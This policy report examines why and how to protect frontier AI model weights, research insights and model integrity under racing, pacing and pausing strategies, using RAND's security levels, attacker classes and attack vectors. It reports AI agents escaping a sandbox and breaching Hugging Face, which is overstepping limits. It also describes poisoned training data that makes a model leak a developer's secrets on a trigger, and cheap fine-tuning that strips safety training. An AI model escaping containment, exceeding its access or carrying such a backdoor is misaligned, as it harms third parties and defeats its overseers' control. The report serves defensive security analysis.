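# Securing frontier AI model weights and infrastructure at any pace of development

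## What model weights are and what the argument over pace is about

The AI models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output through an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. A model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training program sets these numbers, rather than engineers choosing them. It starts from more or less random values and adjusts them over weeks or months, using thousands of specialised chips, until the network predicts its training data well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has a working model.

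A unit of the network takes inputs x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, applies one further fixed operation and passes the result on. Training sets both the w's, which are weights in the strict sense, and b, which is called a "bias". RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts both as weights in its report on protecting them from theft, as does common usage. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, before training begins. Running a model requires the weights, the architecture and suitable chips, but not the training data or training code.

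This report covers frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Theft is not a concern for these open-weight models because, as RAND points out, there is no value in guarding a copy of a public file.

### The file and its copies

Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, so a round example has to serve. Take a model with one trillion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight:

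1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

RAND also put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file, to 1 terabyte at one byte per weight, so 2 terabytes is only a working figure. That much data fits on a portable drive, but RAND regards the size as a help to the defender because a large network transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one. The architecture is much less information, and an engineer can take it out of the building by remembering it.

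A developer keeps many copies of a model's weights, and RAND lists five environments in which it has to protect them, roughly following the model's life. During training, the weights sit in the chips' memory, and the training program saves snapshots to storage so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. Researchers then experiment on the trained weights, for instance by fine-tuning them, which means training them briefly on a small set of extra examples. The developer's staff use the model internally. Customers use it through an application programming interface (API), an online channel that accepts requests and returns outputs, and a busy service keeps full copies running on many groups of chips, often in several data centres. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises. A thief needs only one copy, so a badly guarded research copy can undo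 the protection around all the others.

Encryption protects the weights file in storage and in transit, but chips ordinarily compute on unencrypted numbers, so a readable copy exists wherever the model is running. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers users' requests and can read the weights there. The attacker is working remotely and cannot plug in a USB drive, so they have to send a very large file out over the server's own network connection. Copying data out of the systems meant to hold it, without authorisation, is called exfiltration.

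### What a thief gains

The file is useless without chips to run it. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte model needs 25 of them just to hold its weights, and some more for working space. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. Getting this many chips is hard for an individual, but anyone who can rent or buy a few dozen has enough hardware. Training takes far more computing power. RAND cites estimates of thousands of chip-years for OpenAI's GPT-4, at a reported cost of $78 million, and of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief also has to know the architecture, which the structure of the weights may partly reveal, and needs some skill in machine learning. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report,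 told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#195*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that these requirements were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants it for. Frontier models age quickly, so a country that steals one to compete economically has a model that its developer will soon surpass. Even so, Nevo thought a theft might give the thief years of advantage, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives the same estimate for the advantage the victim loses. Nevo worried more about abuse, where a model's age hardly matters, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

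Many of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so they don't come with the file. These include software on the developer's servers that screens requests and outputs, limits on use, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts and close them. The refusals trained into the weights do come with the file, but fine-tuning removes them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and in another, Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples. Llama 2 is an old model, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites findings from the UK AI Security Institute that later safety training was no harder to remove as of 2025, when a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes were still enough.

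Exploiting this weakness does not require theft. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold to customers. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can respond by closing the account, repairing the model or withdrawing it, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines.

### Confirmed thefts so far

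The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had written in 2024 that a leading model's weights had already leaked irretrievably once, and perhaps twice, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. Meta, for example, had been giving its weights to outside researchers on request.

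The nearest thing to a confirmed case since then comes from Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The company said that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese account, is more specific and lists the unfinished model weights of a few customers. It also describes the intruders as criminals who wanted access tokens to resell, which suggests that the weights were not their main target. Fireworks said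 that the models were "impacted", but not that anyone had copied them. The models were customers' partly trained ones, not a frontier developer's finished model.

Three other incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft but were different. In April a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes people using the running model rather than holding a copy of its weights. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached production credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. That breach was serious, but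 it was not weight theft. In September three American agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies capability through ordinary queries without taking the weights.

The short list is not very reassuring, because copying leaves the original in place and the owner may notice nothing missing. Most of the intruders RAND classes as advanced persistent threats, chiefly states, go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the great majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers were inside their victims' networks for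 about 14 months before anyone caught them. From this record, there may have been no thefts of frontier weights, or several.

### Three things to protect

The weights are the obvious thing to protect, wherever a copy sits.

Network links into and between data centres carry customers' requests, staff logins and software updates. Developers also use them to move finished weights from the site where they were trained to the sites that serve customers, and in some cases to spread one training run over several buildings. An attacker with access to a link can watch the traffic on it, and one already inside a data centre's systems needs the link to get a stolen file out.

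Cryptography protects both. Encryption scrambles a file or a stream of traffic so that only someone with the right key can read it, and digital signatures let a machine check that an update or a login comes from its supposed sender. An attacker who breaks the underlying mathematics or steals a key can read encrypted files or forge updates that pass as genuine, even if the building is physically secure.

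### RAND's five security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system can probably withstand.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones firing off untargeted attacks |
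| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over a hundred such operations a year |
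| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

Each level includes every control from the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than it looks, because SL2 does not cover threats from the company's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, requiring only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks, and in 2024 it judged that no developer could yet build one. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, and some held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore better understood as informed judgement than as measurement. The scale also does not determine which level a given model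 should have.

### Racing, pacing and pausing

People now argue publicly over how fast frontier AI should advance, and three positions recur in the debate. In *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) covered an open letter that summer whose signatories wanted the pace of development brought under control.

Racing means developing frontier AI as fast as possible, usually to stay ahead of a rival company or country. A developer that races starts training its next model as soon as it has the chips and the ideas, and treats delay as a disadvantage.

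Pacing means slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety and security work can keep up. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August 2026, when, according to Axios, it paused some model work and held back its Astra model while re-examining its safety practices.

A pause is a halt to frontier development, by one country or by international agreement. It would stop new frontier models from appearing, but existing models and every stored copy of their weights would remain.

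Much of the argument over pace stems from wide disagreement among informed people about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and what rivals would do if one side slowed down. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely and rivals would press ahead regardless tend to favour racing, and those who think the opposite tend to favour a pause, though many hold a mix of these views. These positions all concern when the next model should arrive, and a developer who holds any of them may guard its existing weights well or badly.

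## Reasons for security under each view of how fast to go

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter in August and found pacing to be a popular but vague idea. Since then, the argument has mostly been about China and whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. People on every side have reasons to want model weights kept safe, but those reasons differ and support different amounts of security.

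### Racing

People who want to race fear falling behind for good. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, wrote that the real threat was Americans panicking, slowing down and losing to China. Thiessen took this reasoning from Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. Brose thinks AI is different because each generation helps to build the next, so the leading country also improves faster and the other may never catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took the same side and said President Trump had the right instinct.

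This view also gives a reason for security. The best-known version of the argument is Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It argues that a rival can match decades of work and enormous spending by copying one file, so a country that can't guard the file is "just building AGI for the CCP". AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people across most mental work, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party. Brose's point about compounding makes the theft worse for the victim. If AI builds better AI, the most damaging model to lose is one that can do AI research by itself, because the thief can use it to build a successor. IFP expects foreign adversaries to make such a model a priority for this reason, and judges that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from taking it.

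All of this assumes that a thief would gain a large part of the lead, which a committed racer has some grounds to doubt. Frontier models become outdated quickly, and the racer plans to have a better one by the time the thief has the old one running. Rivals also gain a good deal of capability without theft. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that distillation cannot bring Chinese developers level with American ones but can bring them within a few months. If the rival is going to be three months behind anyway, stealing the current model gains it about three months. A security programme that delays the leader's next model by three months would then lose about as much of the lead as the theft it prevents, so on this reasoning the leader's best protection is to build the next model quickly.

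Relying on stolen models to become outdated works against a single theft, but much less well against an intruder who stays. The attackers who used the software company SolarWinds to reach other victims were inside its systems for more than a year before anyone caught them. If a company finished a new model every six months, an intruder with that much time could copy two or three models soon after each one was ready. During that time, the company would have almost no lead over the intruder's employer, however fast it developed models. The argument also fails for a model that can do AI research, since the thief's copy would be improving too.

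A racer therefore has a strong reason to pay for security that finds intruders and keeps them out, and a weaker reason to accept anything that slows training. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that racers' beliefs about China can also support delay. In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and Harjas infers that a state could do far more. Harjas concludes that American companies should not push the frontier at all until they can withstand attacks by states.

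### Pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the best-known case for pacing in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents that was more capable and no better behaved could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

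Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators embedded in each company would confirm that they had. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to persuade authoritarian governments to join. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are capable enough to study, and Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on aligning models with what people want would greatly reduce the risk.

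Anthropic had argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering the advantage they already had. Amodei kept that premise when he called for a slower pace. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, quotes and summarises his argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pass them. He thinks those projects could then dominate democracies militarily.

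IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at six to nine. With an eight-month lead, American companies could reach the next dangerous level of capability up to eight months later than they otherwise would and still get there first. If China steals the best American model, the lead drops to zero that day, and every further month of caution puts China a month ahead. American companies can therefore safely use their lead to slow down only if their models are secure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, calls the lead "functionally illusory" if another country can erase most of it overnight by distillation or theft.

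Even with no theft, an eight-month lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. The rest has to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. IFP estimates that much tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment would add several months, and it cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. It thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Guarding the weights would not lengthen the lead, but it matters more as the lead grows, because one successful theft could wipe out all of it.

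The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November. Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay proposes legislation that would include a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to build its successors. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Amodei's argument about China had softened slightly by then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now says that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This limit is less definite than a number of months, but a theft would still reduce the advantage.

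Two doubts about this argument come from people who also want development to slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would prefer a pause but has also worked out ways of pacing development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slowing the American frontier also slows China, which then has weaker models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal. Pacing therefore provides some of the protection that security would. A stolen model would be less dangerous, but the theft would still close the gap between the two countries, and Amodei's argument depends on that gap.

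Bauschard questions whether a lead in frontier models amounts to a military lead. A country can have the best model and still trail in factories, drones or energy, so being a few months ahead on models might not decide any military outcome. If this is right, weight theft is less of a threat to the balance of power, though a stolen model would be just as dangerous in a particular attack.

### What the advantage in chips changes

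Parrack argues that the American lead over China in computing power, or compute, matters more than the lead people usually talk about, which is a few months of research. Parrack puts the compute lead at about nine to one, IFP at about ten to one, and Wang at about seven to one. Nobody can copy a data centre over the internet, so if Parrack is right, a theft would reduce the American lead by less than counting it in months suggests.

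Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers cannot split all of their work into pieces that run side by side. The two numbers fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute:

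√3.5 ≈ 1.87

An American company could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security or customers. The other half of the argument is that the United States could also run more AI once models are developed. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run several AI defenders for each attacker.

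On these figures a theft is a setback from which a pacing country can recover. The thief starts level, but the American company gains 0.9 months on it for every month that both work at full speed. Rebuilding an eight-month lead takes

8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 9 months

and for those nine months the American company is racing. If it holds its research to twice the rival's compute, so as to leave more for safety, the square-root rule gives a speed of about 1.4 times the rival's, and recovery takes about 19 months. A theft in this picture costs the United States most of a year of caution, or longer if it insists on staying cautious while it recovers. Another theft in the meantime sets it back again.

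This answers the fatalist view that one theft would make all pacing pointless, but it is less reassuring about security than it first seems. Parrack doesn't offer the chip advantage as a replacement for secure weights, and counts time to secure American companies among the benefits of pacing. IFP calculates that the United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that approved sales, smuggling, overseas manufacture and rented cloud services reduce the advantage in use to ten times. Parrack is also comparing two countries, and while having nine times as many models helps against a rival state's hackers, it may not help against a group that wants one biological weapon. IFP notes that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to mount than defences.

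### Pausing

The AI Futures Project thinks pacing won't gain nearly enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. The group modelled a 60 to 90 day waiting period and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Its researchers Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a stronger measure, limiting companies to using 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable, would gain about a year. They regard that year as time to arrange something more durable.

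Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group's own proposal for a slowdown is Plan A. Another proposal, Plan S, is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. Under Plan S, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, bans research leading towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and checks compliance by tracking AI chips and how they are used. If talks fail and China is determined to race, Lifland falls back on Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing the race and tries to slow China down in other ways.

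Agreements of this kind depend on inspectors being able to find the large sites that frontier training needs. IFP makes the same point about verification generally, saying that it works only if each side is confident that the other has no undeclared large data centres. Weights stolen from a developer that kept to the agreement undermine this, because they contain the results of the large, visible part of the work. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model and train it a little further, and a much smaller site can hold those. A government that never signed, or one that signed and cheated, could use the weights to start the kind of project the agreement was meant to prevent. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to look for ways of training that need fewer chips.

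The argument assumes that when the pause begins, some existing model is already dangerous to steal or could easily be made dangerous. A supporter of pausing might deny that and say the point of stopping early is to stop before such a model exists. By IFP's figures, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so anyone could already download a model about as capable as the frontier was eight months earlier. A theft would add only the last eight months of progress. If that progress was unremarkable, the agreement should focus on chips and leave weight security to the companies.

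I would not rely on that when AI is improving as unevenly as it has this year, because the last eight months before a pause may include the step that made people want the pause. Lifland's group wants to stop before AI research is fully automated, and a cheating government would most want the models just short of that point.

Keeping model weights secret could also make an agreement to pause harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If everyone pauses while the United States has the best models and keeps them secure, China stays in second place until development restarts. A supporter of pausing could answer that the parties will not trust a pause if one of them can steal the leader's model and secretly continue development. Both points seem right to me, and together they suggest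 that an agreement would have to settle who may use existing frontier models as well as who may train new ones.

### Doubting catastrophe

Many people think talk of AI catastrophe is overblown, and they may favour any of these speeds or have no opinion. IFP does not share this view, but it regards the risks of automated AI research as uncertain. One of its tests, which also suits doubters, is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if those risks turn out to be unlikely. IFP thinks guidelines for protecting model weights are among the measures that pass this test.

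Security protects the owner's investment, because anyone who copies a frontier model can offer the same service without having paid to train it. It also protects everyone else from crime, because a developer cannot cut off a criminal who is running a stolen copy. IFP reports that AI's hacking abilities are doubling roughly every five months, so a stolen copy of this year's model should be considerably more useful to a criminal than a copy of last year's. These reasons apply even for people who don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe, as long as a theft would do more harm than the precautions cost.

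A doubter could fairly reply that the loss is smaller than it looks, because the owner can still sell access to the model, serious customers won't want to buy from a thief, and the model will be out of date in a few months. An owner who reasons like this will pay to keep out criminals and dishonest employees, but may see no business case for the far more expensive work of keeping out a determined intelligence agency.

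The developer's calculation leaves out most of the victims, though. If criminals use a stolen model to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear the damage, and the developer pays only if a court or regulator makes it. Someone who expects nothing worse than more hacking therefore has a reason to support a legal minimum of security, just as people support safety rules for other industries whose accidents hurt outsiders. They would probably set that minimum lower than someone who fears the end of civilisation would.

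### How long the secret has to last

A stolen model keeps its value until a better one replaces it, and how soon that happens depends on the pace of development. So far I have left this out by treating a theft as equally bad whenever it happens and whatever the developer does next.

Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every six months, and a thief copies one on the day it is finished. In a race, the stolen model stays at the frontier for six months. It is two generations old after a year and four after two years. If every leading developer instead pauses for two years on the day of the theft, the stolen model is still as good as any in the world when the pause ends. If its successor then takes another six months to train, the stolen model stays at the frontier for 30 months. Pacing falls in between, and for the table I have assumed that it doubles the cycle to a year.

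| | Race, 6-month cycle | Pacing, 12-month cycle | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a model spends at the frontier | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months, or 30 with a six-month training run afterwards |
| Average frontier time left when a theft comes at a random moment | 3 months | 6 months | 12 to 15 months |
| Generations behind, two years after a theft on the first day | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The pause doesn't necessarily make a theft more likely. Say attackers have a 2 per cent chance of success in any month. Over two years the chance of at least one theft is

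1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38 per cent

at any pace. In the race that risk is spread over four successive models, each with about an 11 per cent chance of theft while it is the newest. In the pause it all falls on one model. The thief in the pause also gets about four times as long at the frontier, going by the averages in the table. To give the paused model the same 11 per cent risk as each of the racing ones, the developer would have to cut the monthly chance from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The required improvement is fourfold because the secret has to last four times as long.

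The two-year figure holds only if rivals pause too. If the United States pauses alone with an eight-month lead and China continues at its previous pace, China will reach the American level in eight months without stealing anything, so even perfect secrecy protects the lead only for that long. In an international pause, nobody is supposed to be catching up. A stolen copy might then be the only way to reach the frontier, so the weights have to stay secure until the pause ends.

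A thief outside the agreement could also keep improving the stolen model. On Parrack's figures, a Chinese company does research at a little over half the speed of an American one. Two years of its work would equal about a year of American work, or two six-month generations. By the end of the pause, the thief could be two generations ahead of everyone who kept to it. A smaller or better hidden project would make less progress, and inspectors might find it first.

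A race can also make a stolen model less useful for crime and attacks, because defenders get better models every few months. If the frontier's hacking ability doubles every five months, it grows nearly thirtyfold in two years, and a hacking model stolen at the start would then face defences built with a much stronger one. In a pause, defenders have the same model as the thief, although they can run more copies and have two years to repair the weaknesses it finds. A stolen model that helps with biological weapons is a worse case, because better frontier models don't produce vaccines and protective equipment as quickly as they improve defences against hacking.

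Developers in a race lack the time to build strong security. Aschenbrenner wrote that protecting weights "takes years of preparation and practice to get right". If strong protection against states takes 18 months to put in place, a racing developer will go through three generations of models before it is ready. Each of those models will be exposed during the period when it matters most, and the fourth will be the first to be protected. Racing developers also keep adding data centres and changing their systems, so the systems their engineers set out to secure may have changed by the time they finish.

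A pause gives those engineers a stable system to work on, and the developer can move people from training to help. But a pause that begins before the protection is ready leaves the best model in the world exposed for 18 of its 24 months. A thief who steals the model in the second month can use it for the remaining 22, and no later security work will get the copy back. Lifland wants the pause to begin as soon as possible, so on this timeline the security work has to start before the pause does. The same goes for encryption, since an intruder who steals an encrypted copy of the weights has until the end of the pause to find a way to read it.

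## Deciding whom and what to defend against

Strong protection takes a long time to build, and no developer can build all of it at once. Security engineers use a threat model to decide what to do first. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes they could take. To make one, engineers list the assets worth attacking, the attackers and the routes, and then rank the combinations. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can use the same lists, but they will rank the combinations differently because they disagree about how much harm each kind of attack would do.

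### Assets

The weights are usually the first thing to protect, because a thief with enough chips can run them immediately. A developer's research know-how is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight could be a new network design, a better way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model on fewer chips.

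Better methods reduce the computing that a given result requires. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed standard halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is a gain of

2¹·⁵ ≈ 2.8 times

A year's lead in methods is worth nearly as much as the 3.5-fold advantage in chips that Parrack attributes to a leading American company over its Chinese counterpart. A company with both would have an effective advantage of about ten to one, and a rival that stole the methods would cut it to 3.5 to one. In practice, the rival would gain less from theft than this, because researchers have already published many of those methods.

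Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made chatbots far more useful. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have improved any language model they trained, but would have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to do so. A criminal gang has little use for a training method except to sell it, so these methods mainly need protecting from rival developers and states.

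Research insights are harder to contain than model weights. A developer can keep its weights only on a few guarded servers, and a thief then has to transfer terabytes of data to steal them. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but the most valuable insights aren't always the largest, so a developer can't rely on size to protect them.

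The main defence for know-how is compartmentalisation, giving people only the knowledge their own work requires. This hampers research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across teams. A company might therefore decide to protect its weights against states but its know-how only against ordinary professional hackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable. However, stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

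The third asset is the model's integrity. An intruder who can reach the weights might alter them rather than steal them, which can make the model's output wrong or even dangerous, as SecurityWeek points out. An intruder could also tamper with the training data or the code that runs the model, perhaps so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one version in which poisoned training data causes a deployed model to collect a developer's secrets and leak them when triggered. If a developer uses the model to help build its successor, the damage could carry over.

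Protection against theft only partly protects against sabotage. A thief has to read the weights and get a very large file out, but a saboteur needs permission to change something and may not need to take anything, so limits on outgoing data do little against sabotage. The developer also has to control who can alter the weights, data and code, and keep clean copies to restore. A digital signature on the finished weights will expose later changes, but it won't reveal that someone poisoned the data during training, because the model was already poisoned when the developer signed it. RAND's 2024 report does not cover integrity, so a developer that meets one of its security levels may not have dealt with tampering.

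### Attackers

RAND's five classes of attacker, labelled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity", describe operations rather than organisations. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
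| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less money but real access |
| OC4, standard state operation | 100, including spies and cybersecurity specialists | A year | $10 million | State powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

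The same intelligence agency can appear in either of the last two rows. A state can mount far fewer OC5 operations than OC4 ones, so a developer has to judge how highly that state would prioritize it as a target.

The budgets can mislead. An attacker can buy a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. RAND warns against treating that price as the cost of an attack, because a state that already owns a zero-day pays little to use it again. States can also get zero-days in bulk, and a developer whose layers of defence can withstand two may not withstand fifty. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most of the flaws reported from China before a fix exists.

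RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. For example, a firewall doesn't stop an engineer whose job includes handling the weights from stealing them. Staff outside research can also be a risk. RAND's interviewees described systems with several layers of encryption in which someone in operations or the legal department had emergency access to all the keys.

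Defending only against outsiders is a common mistake that leaves gaps even against them, because an outsider can gain an employee's permissions by taking over the employee's account or bribing the employee. Requiring two people to approve copying the weights defends against both methods, and against an employee who was dishonest from the start.

AI systems acting against their instructions are a newer kind of attacker that RAND's 2024 classes don't cover. Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, in the July attack on Hugging Face. They took no weights, but the incident shows that a developer's own models can carry out a serious intrusion while pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended.

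The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but closer to insiders at OpenAI, which had set up the machines they were running on. A developer can defend against such agents much as it would against an employee it doesn't fully trust, by giving an agent access only to what its task requires, isolating risky tests from the internet, and keeping the monitoring where the agent cannot alter it. The developer can take these precautions without knowing whether the agent has hostile aims. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a milder problem that also requires no bad intent, in which an internal coding assistant with access to everyone's code shows restricted material to an employee who has no right to see it.

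### Routes

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that would help an attacker steal weights. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets.

| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had an exploit that for years let its clients infect iPhones unnoticed |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and Nvidia, partly by deceiving staff |
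| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened its encryption devices |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 |
| Attacking AI software or models | 5 | A malicious package got into early-release versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework |
| Gaining difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach isolated networks |
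| Gaining physical access | 7 | Someone could plant a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device |
| Attacking the supply chain | 3 | The SolarWinds intruders reached their victims through a software supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | An attacker could bribe or blackmail staff, or get an agent hired |

A theft would normally combine several of these. Someone might trick an employee into giving up a password, use that account to get into a research system, and find an old copy of the weights that the security team had forgotten about. The insights report keeps most of the list and adds six vectors. These include drawing a researcher out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder, neither of which would get a thief much of a 2-terabyte weights file.

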